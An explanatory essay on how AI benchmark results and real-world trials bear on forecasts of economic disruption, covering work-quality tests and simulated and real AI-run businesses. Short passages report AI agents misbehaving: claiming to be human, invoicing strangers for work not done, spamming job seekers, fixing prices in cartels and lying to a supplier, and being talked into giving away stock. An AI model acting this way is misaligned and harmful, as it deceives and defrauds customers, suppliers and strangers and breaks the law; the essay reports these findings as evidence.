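# Current AI Limits and Forecasts of Economic Disruption: How to Weigh Benchmark and Deployment Evidence

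## What is being forecast and what counts as evidence

Forecasts of economic disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when AI will cause a large change in employment, wages or output. Forecasters draw on two kinds of evidence. *Benchmark evidence* means AI's scores on a fixed set of tasks under controlled conditions. *Deployment evidence* means data on AI in real work, including usage logs, field experiments, and employment and output statistics. AI researchers usually start from benchmarks and economists from statistics. Forecasters disagree about whether AI's failures on long, open-ended work should lead them to predict later dates.

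As of December 2026, the evidence looks contradictory. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000, according to the commentator thezvi in *AI #196*. Also in November, the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* In October, the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global saw "no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

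The kind of problem partly explains the contradiction. A conjecture has a fixed statement, and a computer can check every step of the proof. Office work seldom has either advantage. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks, goals shift partway through, and people may not agree afterwards on whether the job was done well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but still has great trouble working out what the user wanted. So a task's difficulty for a human expert is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, though this doesn't settle what to do with a forecast.

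### Two opposite inferences

A common conclusion is that disruption is far off because AI agents fail at long tasks. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out many steps towards a goal. In January 2026 the best model scored 24% on APEX-Agents, a test that the training-data company Mercor built from the queries of lawyers, consultants and bankers. Geo News' *AI still unprepared to replace humans in office settings, study finds* (2026) concluded that a full takeover of office jobs was not near. Researchers at UC Berkeley built another test to check the prediction that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

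The opposite conclusion is that disruption is near because scores are rising fast. People often cite the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its *automation rate* is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. That rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) took this as a sign of real progress in automating online freelance work. By November the rate was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its newest model.

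Both arguments start from true statements, and both need premises that people tend to leave out.

The argument from failure assumes that the model itself fell short, rather than the way somebody ran it. Every agent runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into scaffold, budget and prompting to get a model's best performance. With poor elicitation a model can fail at things it is able to do, so a low score sets only a lower limit on its ability. Differences in set-up also make it harder to compare models. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches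 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains.

The argument also assumes that the failure will last until the date of the forecast. This is its weakest premise. Designers pick tasks that current models can't do, so a new benchmark often starts near its *floor*, where nearly every model fails. Months or years later it reaches *saturation*, where models solve nearly every task. Lee traces this course in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, when guessing would have given 25%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't legitimately score much higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. At either end, a much better model may score about the same as its predecessor. Between the two ends, scores can move very quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and its immediate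 successor 41.3%.

AI could cause economic disruption before it succeeds at long-horizon tasks, because jobs also contain many short tasks. A *long-horizon task* needs many dependent steps, where early choices affect later ones. In a market study, for example, a badly chosen data source in the first hour can spoil the conclusion a week later. Suppose a team of ten people spends half its time on short tasks that AI can do, and checking the AI's output would take a tenth of the team's time. Six people could then handle the old workload, even though no agent had finished a long project. The firm might cut four jobs or take on more work, and we can't tell which from a test of the agent.

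The argument from trend also has gaps. It holds only if a rising score reflects skill that carries over to work outside the test, and there is reason to doubt that. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their models to the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that strong benchmark performance doesn't always translate into usefulness.

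The rise also has to continue through the hardest part of the scale, and how much of the scale remains depends on the scoring rule. AA-Briefcase tests models on multi-week office projects, with relevant facts scattered across Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of tasks. Measured by the share of criteria met, scores are already well above the bottom of the scale (Fable 5.2 meets 66.1% on a later version), but a client who needs the whole project to be right would look at the share of tasks that meet every criterion.

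Even if benchmark scores keep climbing, forecasts of economic disruption also assume that firms will change how they work. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that businesses are spending billions to give workers AI tools but that most haven't figured out what to do after that. Benchmark trends provide less evidence about this assumption than about the others in a forecast.

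### Four forecast targets

Much of the disagreement disappears once forecasters name the event they are predicting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a system with some capability exists, products and workflows incorporate it, and productivity or labour markets begin to change measurably. They point out that an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. They also discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. People often treat these two events as one, yet the survey's dates are 69 years apart. Wording may explain some of that large gap,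 since different framings of one definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

For judging test results it helps to split the capability stage in two, because an agent can pass a test and still be too unreliable or too expensive to leave alone with the work. That makes four targets:

- *test capability*: AI can do a task in a test;
- *unaided work*: AI does the task at acceptable quality and cost without help;
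- *adoption*: firms use AI widely for the task;
- *economic change*: employment or output changes measurably.

The table has a sample question for each, and also one for *autonomous economic decision-making*, in which AI chooses prices, purchases, investments or staffing without a person approving each choice. The thresholds are only examples.

| Target | Question | Resolution rule |
|---|---|---|
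| Test capability | Will an AI agent reach an automation rate of 80% on the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2027? | The best score that the index's maintainers publish by that date, on the projects in use in December 2026 |
| Unaided work | Will one AI model meet Epoch's employee standard in all five categories of work from its October 2026 test by 31 December 2028, for less than the employee's time costs? | Epoch publishes the result on the October 2026 tasks; nobody corrects the output; the cost includes failed runs. Void if Epoch stops testing |
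| Adoption | Will 30% of US firms with at least 250 employees have AI agents answering customers, with no person reviewing each reply, by 31 December 2029? | An official survey of firms for the last quarter of 2029 or, failing that, a private survey of at least 1,000 such firms chosen at random |
| Economic change | Will US employment of customer service representatives in May 2030 be at least 30% below its level in May 2025? | Occupational estimates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics; void if total employment has fallen by more than 5% |
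| Autonomous economic decision-making | Will a company listed in the US report by 31 December 2028 that an AI agent made purchases worth $100 million within a year, with no person approving each one? | A statement in a filing with the US securities regulator; the agent must run on a language model |

Writing down the rule exposes problems that a vague forecast hides. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because a model could do it, so a question about "Epoch's tasks" would get harder over time unless the question fixed the list. Customer service jobs might move abroad, so a "yes" to the employment question would still need some evidence that AI was the cause. Precise rules also narrow the event, which Sarma and colleagues suspect is why prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions.

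The gap between what AI models can do on tests and what they can do unaided at work is mostly due to reliability and cost. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reported. This is a much stricter measure than a single attempt, since an agent with a 90% chance of being right on each independent attempt would get all five right only 59% of the time. If nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong, a person has to check them all, which reduces the saving. Costs also vary widely between models, from about $0.04 per task on AA-Briefcase for the cheapest to over $31 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder.

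Autonomous decision-making has no fixed place in this sequence. Conventional software has set air fares and traded shares for decades, so the sample question specifies a language model. A firm may also let an AI make decisions it makes badly, if they are small and easy to reverse, or keep decisions for people that the AI makes well. In November, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to coming park and water projects, and asked for permission to start sending records requests to local governments. Mollick found the plan impressive but went no further, partly because he worried that customers would get too little for their money. The trial is evidence that an agent can plan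 a business, but the decision to go ahead stayed with Mollick, and the trial couldn't show whether the agent would have run the business well.

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the four targets can be reached only after the one before it. She gives test capability a 60% chance by her chosen date. If that happens, she gives unaided work a 50% chance, then adoption 40%, then economic change 30%. Multiplying these gives economic change a 3.6% chance. A striking new score on the Remote Labor Index then leads her to raise test capability from 60% to 90%. If her estimates for the later steps stay the same, this 30-point increase raises the chance of economic change by less than two points, to 5.4%.

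In practice, later steps can happen before or without earlier ones. The team of ten above could shrink without any agent reaching the standard for unaided work, and some firms may slow their hiring because they expect better AI next year. A surprising score might also justify raising the later probabilities, for instance if the new model is much cheaper to run. The forecaster should then say which step she has changed and why.

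### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator tends to move before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Benchmark results usually come first because testers can run a new model as soon as they have access, sometimes before its release. Employment and output figures take longer. A firm has to buy the system, decide who answers for its mistakes and rearrange the work, and it may then reduce staff only as people leave. The effect also has to be large enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuations, and statisticians have to collect and publish the numbers. The *adoption lag* is the time between AI being able to do a task and firms using it widely for that task, and its length is one of the main things that forecasters dispute. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the initial adoption of electricity by two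 to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

This affects how to read the remark by Apollo's economist. Productivity figures available in October 2026 reflect what firms had done by then, largely with older models and before much reorganisation. They are good evidence that large-scale economic change had not yet arrived, but weak evidence about 2030, because people who expect rapid change by then and people who expect none could both have predicted today's flat figures. If the figures stay flat for several more years while firms use capable agents widely, forecasts of rapid change will be much harder to defend.

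A leading indicator can also move without the expected change following, or fail to move before a change occurs. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that economic transformation depends on how well AI systems coordinate with people and with one another, which ordinary benchmarks don't capture. On that account, a coordination improvement too small to register on any benchmark could reorganise an economy near its tipping point, while dramatic capability gains might barely change firms in an economy far from it.

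Some measures fall in between. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compares the capability of agents with real-world use in nine occupations. Such usage data is evidence about adoption, but sorting conversations by occupation doesn't measure whether the model did the task well. *Organizing Intelligence* recommends tracking what firms spend on AI relative to their human payroll. For a forecast about jobs, this ratio is probably a more useful early signal than another benchmark score, because a firm that replaces staff with agents has to pay for the agents, and that spending should be visible before the effect on jobs appears in occupational statistics.

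## Tests in which an AI agent runs a business

Simulated businesses come closer than any other kind of benchmark to measuring autonomous economic decision-making. An agent receives a company and some money, then spends months of simulated time setting prices, buying inventory or assigning staff without anyone approving its choices. Its score is usually the money it has at the end. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem for the forecasts people readily draw from them, that AI managers are a long way off if the agent goes bankrupt and close if it gets rich. The workings of one simulator help to explain why.

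### One simulated company from start to finish

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent runs it for up to 500 simulated days. If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Otherwise the agent's score is the cash the company holds on the last day.

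The agent works week by week and can take any number of steps before moving to the next week. It acts by writing Python code that calls 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, add server capacity, pay for customer support and negotiate with large customers. To find out how the company is doing, it queries a database of 19 tables and reads a simulated social network where customers complain. It must infer from the data how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay and when competitors will improve their products. At the start of each week, the scaffold deletes the record of earlier steps, and the agent keeps only what it has written in a memory file.

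The consequences of a decision often arrive late. If the agent cuts customer support, its cash improves at once, but unresolved problems then lower the quality that customers perceive. Customers who now find the quality below the minimum they will accept for the price cancel on their next billing date. Unhappy customers also damage the company's reputation, so its advertising brings in fewer new prospects. These losses appear some weeks after the gain, mixed with the effects of the economic cycle, rival products and everything else the agent has changed in the meantime.

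Sixteen models each ran the simulated business three times. Only three finished any run with more than $1 million: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million in its best run), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million). Four models went bankrupt in every run. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, although all three of its runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events.

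A fixed set of rules that used no language model earned $15.8 million, more than any of the models. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Chen and colleagues tested many versions of the rules in the simulator and kept the best, whereas each agent had to learn about the market while spending its own money. Still, the result shows that a simple policy could have done much better than most of the agents.

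The scaffold made a large difference. Most runs used a minimal one, with a command line, file tools and the memory file. When the researchers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, their developers' own coding agents, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse. Testing only with those scaffolds would therefore have understated what both models could do. The researchers suspect that the coding agents' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused the drop.

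Even in shorter runs of 50 days, no model that the researchers tried finished with more than its starting cash. This is some evidence that the length of the task isn't the only problem, though a shorter run also leaves less time for advertising and research to pay off.

The published numbers have also changed a lot. In June 2026, Blogspan's *CEO-Bench* reported about $47 million for Fable 5 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, and three models beat the fixed rules. In the current version of the paper, the rules still earn $15.8 million, but GPT-5.5's best completed run ends with $33,000. A forecaster who changed a predicted date because of the June figures would now have to reconsider it.

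### Vending machines, contracts and online shops

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, began this work in 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which an agent ran a single simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs that went wrong, and the agents seldom recovered. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents got stuck in loops, invented facts and made legal threats.

In the harder successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email and pays $2 a day for the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or substitute other goods, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 led early in 2026 with an average final balance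 of just over $8,000, and Gemini 3 Pro had just under $5,500. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

YC-Bench tests whether an agent can learn which clients to avoid. The agent runs a start-up with eight employees and earns money by completing contracts before their deadlines. About a third of the clients pay well, but once the agent accepts a job from them, the workload grows at least threefold and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a notepad. He et al. reported in April 2026 that only three of 12 models, Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, consistently ended with more than the initial $200,000. All three averaged more than $1 million. Two others made a profit on average. Failure to spot the bad clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

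*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to online retail, with products and suppliers based on data from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The agent can run up to four shops at once. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. After the agent ships an order, the platform holds the payment for nine days, and the agent must then withdraw the money before using it to pay bills. Most models made money, but ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Alibaba's Qwen team led the work and included its own models, one of which ranked first among models with downloadable weights.

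| Test | Starting money and length | Models and runs | Best result | Models that ended above their starting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs | $500, one year | 63 models, 5 runs each | $15,515 on average (GPT-6 Astra) | At least the top ten, on average |
| YC-Bench, He and colleagues | $200,000, one year | 12 models, 3 runs each | $1.27 million on average (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5 of 12, on average |
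| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | $1 million, 500 days | 16 models, 3 runs each | $12.6 million in the best run (Claude Fable 5) | 3 of 16, in their best run |
| E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues | 100,000 yuan, one year | 18 models, 5 runs each | 1.43 million yuan on average (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 15 of 18, on average |

A model's apparent business sense depends heavily on the simulator, so someone who sees only one result can form a confident but badly incomplete picture of the model. Claude Opus 4.7 turned $500 into almost $11,000 on Vending-Bench 2, about 22 times its starting money. On E-Commerce Bench it made 2.6 times its starting money. In its best run on CEO-Bench, it lost 93% of its starting money.

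### Old failures and persistent ones

Total breakdowns have become rarer. Andon Labs reports that the best models on Vending-Bench 2 now use their tools at a steady rate for the whole year. Fan and colleagues looked for a collapse late in the year and mainly found that growth slowed after the first quarter. Fourteen of the 18 models they tested never went bankrupt.

But agents still often fail to act on what they have learned. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct formula for whether its staff could meet a deadline. It wrote the formula in its notes, along with a rule to do one job at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. The test's instructions partly explain this failure, because they told agents to run several jobs at once when possible. They don't explain why Opus 4.6, the best performer, took a job from a client on its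 own blacklist.

Newer models had similar trouble on E-Commerce Bench. They repeatedly bought the same items from the same honest suppliers, 8,647 times in all, yet 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down over the year. They also went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice, though the agents received no message identifying who had sent a bad batch.

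Agents also repeatedly run out of cash, even when they sell at a profit. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before they had received any revenue. Across all the runs, agents started 177 days with an overdrawn bank account. On 66 of those days, they had enough money in their platform wallet to cover the shortfall but hadn't withdrawn it.

Many agents do too little. Half the models on E-Commerce Bench changed their prices fewer than three times a year on average, even though demand varied with the seasons and promotions. On CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting spending and waiting. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after all these results, so they may no longer have some of these problems, but a trial with real money suggests that they still have others.

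### Trials with real customers

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs started Project Vend, in which an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI and related companies by that August. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people could help with orders and restocking for a fee.

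The *Wall Street Journal* hosted another trial in December 2025, this time with a second agent acting as chief executive, which didn't help. The agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Reporters manipulated the shop's agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Simulated customers rarely attempt this kind of manipulation.

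Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how the vending machines led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to run it, with two human employees. Luna found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekends. The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which drew on a Bloomberg story. In September, Slashdot was still reporting heavy losses and no customers. By contrast, an AI-run café in Stockholm had a strong first two weeks, if PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is right.

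Neither result shows how much was due to the agent's skill. The San Francisco shop pays about $250 a day in rent alone, and a human manager might have lost money there too. The café may have attracted people curious about an AI manager, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they would come back.

Agents have done worse when they had to find a business idea and customers by themselves. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September 2026 trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them, and Muse was idle for over 40 hours.

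Andon Labs then tried stricter rules and newer models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $698, 11 of them by Claude, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元.

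The figures for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give an average loss of $89 for Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, 新智元 reports. The ranking by profit in this trial is therefore a poor measure of which model is best at business. The losses are also weak evidence that AI agents manage badly, since few new businesses recover their set-up costs in 77 hours, whoever runs them. I think the number of sales is stronger evidence.

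The 15 businesses made twelve sales in total, which suggests that finding customers is still a serious weakness for AI agents, although the ban on contacting strangers removed a common way to get first customers.

Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business but stopped it before it had customers, so the test falls between a simulation and a real trial. The model had read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of its alerts for equipment sellers, and it estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%, according to One Useful Thing. But it assumed that some of the necessary infrastructure would be easy to create, and Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, doubted that it could handle every part of sales and marketing. He thought a few hours of human work a week could cover the work the model couldn't do. If he is right, an AI could do most of the work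 of a small business well before it could run one alone.

### Predicting what a change will do

A manager also has to predict the effects of a decision before making it, and people get this wrong too. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) recounts how Australia's Commonwealth Bank said in July 2025 that it would replace 45 customer service jobs with a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August.

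Siddiqui and Perera tested this skill in simulated call centres for 14 fictional banks. They built the simulator from real call records and ran ten models twice on each bank. Each model first read management reports and chose a plan, such as moving staff to the evening. Every model then forecast the effects of the same list of changes. The simulator replayed identical calls with and without each change, so the researchers could measure its effect exactly, which a real company cannot do.

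Seven models chose plans that cost 5% to 7% less than carrying on as before. In half its runs, GPT-6 Astra found a better plan than a computer search of 540 options. On average, the models predicted the direction of every effect correctly, but they exaggerated the size of several. They expected an AI voice agent to raise the share of callers who had to call again by about half a percentage point, roughly five times the simulated effect. The simulated effect depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about voice agents, so the models might be less wrong about real call centres than this comparison suggests. A clearer fault is that no model explicitly recommended changing nothing, even at two banks where no available plan reliably helped.

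Siddiqui and Perera also tested 12 models outside the simulator, giving them disguised descriptions of 33 real organisational changes and comparing their forecasts with what had happened. The models that forecast well in the simulator generally did so here too, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings), though the uncertainty interval ran down to 0.50. This is the best evidence in this group of tests that a simulated score carries over to real firms, but it covers only forecasting, since nobody put the models' recommended plans into practice.

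### What a loss implies

A forecaster who concludes from a simulated loss that AI won't be able to run a business soon is assuming that a competent person would have made money. These tests rarely include human results, so it's hard to tell whether an agent lost money because it managed poorly or because the simulated market was harsh. CEO-Bench and YC-Bench compare agents against simple rules rather than people. For the original Vending-Bench, the software company IntuitionLabs cites a human result of $844, while the best models averaged thousands of dollars.

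Designers choose how harsh the market is. CEO-Bench became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the simulated competitor. Small technical settings also affect results. When He and colleagues let agents see their last 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled, while GPT-5.4 completed far fewer jobs.

The results also go out of date quickly. The record on Vending-Bench 2 has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month. That trend may not continue, but it means that one model's loss is poor evidence of how models will perform two years later.

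A loss can show that an agent is unreliable. An owner can't run a company three times and keep the best result, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies on CEO-Bench matter at least as much as its $11.3 million. They are a good reason not to give that model sole control of a company, but so few runs are not enough to estimate the risk precisely. For example, an agent that goes bankrupt half the time would still survive three independent runs one time in eight.

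### What a profit implies

A profit in a simulation is weak evidence that an AI agent could run a real business, because simulators leave out much of what makes business hard. On CEO-Bench, the product is just a quality score, and the agent never deals with compliance, security or fundraising. Advertising brings in customers according to a formula, whereas in the real trials the agents often attracted hardly any.

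An agent can also profit from conduct that the law forbids. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated their prices in a version of Vending-Bench with competing machines. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other simulations and lied to a supplier about a rival's quote. The earlier Opus 4.8 had largely dropped such tactics, so newer models don't automatically behave better. A real firm that did this could face fines and lose its suppliers' trust, but the simulated business's final balance reflects neither.

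Real businesses also need someone whom others will hold responsible. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's staff, and people at Andon Labs arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Faisal notes that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service in the December trial. Better planning wouldn't remove these obstacles, so a higher simulated profit shouldn't change a forecast much if it depends on them.

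For some questions, another number in the results is more useful than the final balance. One example is the sample question about an AI agent that makes purchases worth $100 million in a year without a person approving each one. A company considering this would care more about whether the agent would pay fraudulent suppliers than about whether it could run a whole business. On E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money of any model, but 18.5% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 earned less than a fifth as much, and 0.12% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers.

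## Tests on complete pieces of paid work

Simulated businesses test an agent's decisions much more than the quality of its work. To measure quality, researchers can give an agent a piece of work that people pay professionals to do, then compare the result with a professional's. The two best-known tests of this kind, released weeks apart in autumn 2025, seemed to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated almost half of the best model's work as good as a professional's or better. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best agent scored 2.5%. Both tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

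### Why the verdicts differed

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks written by professionals from 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average and drew the tasks from their usual work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, both unlabeled, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

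In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). With 14% ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 57%, because it would win half of the other comparisons and get credit for the ties. So Opus 4.1 fell somewhat short of parity, and GPT-5.2 Pro was well past it within five months of the test's release.

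To build the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI mostly bought work that freelancers had already done for clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and collected 550 projects from them. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere online, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200, but a few big ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. One of the longest, at 60 hours, was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features.

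Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The project counts towards the automation rate if most of them decide that the agent satisfied the brief as well as the professional did and that a reasonable client would accept the result.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals devised them from experience | Mostly finished freelance projects |
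| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models and web pages |
| Context | Complete | Complete |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation, who see no labels | Trained evaluators, who use the professional's work as a reference |
| Pass rule | Graders prefer the AI's work or call a tie | As good as the professional's, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
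| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The type of output probably explains most of the gap between GDPval and the RLI. Context can't explain it, because the agent gets everything it needs in both tests. In October 2025, the agents' few successes on the RLI included reports and code for interactive charts, which are close to the work in GDPval, along with logos and simple audio editing. Their failures included floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Often the agent had no good way to check its own work, since checking a building design or a game requires looking around in it.

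The choice of projects made this weakness more prominent. Evaluators had to be able to inspect every result in a web browser, so the researchers left out back-end programming (the parts of software that users don't see), but multimedia work easily met the requirement. GDPval has the opposite slant, towards research and writing.

The pass rules also widen the gap between the scores. On GDPval a model can win with flawed work if the professional's is worse, and appearance counts for a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) points out that the models' advantage disappeared on tasks that called for plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that graders preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often when it was told to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. On the RLI, a polished appearance alone shouldn't be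 enough to pass, and evaluators who know which version is the professional's may judge the other one more harshly.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test of longer workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain is hard to interpret without GPT-6 Astra's score, and outsiders can't rerun the test.

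In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing work by its share of the economy, as GDPval does, because they expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few fields. Their test covers areas such as chip design and quantitative trading and skips government and real estate. That's a sensible way to track the best models, but a forecast of employment across the economy needs GDPval's broader selection.

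### The rise of the RLI score, and what else changed

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists scores up to July 2026, and Anthropic has published later ones. Converting the rates into numbers of projects makes it easier to see how small the early differences were.

| Published | Agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | Known set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | Up to $30 per project |
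| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% | Claude Cowork |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | Codex with screen control and a critic, $50 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | Claude Code with screen control and a critic, $50 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | As for Opus 4.8, but $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% | Highest effort setting |
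| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% | Highest effort setting |
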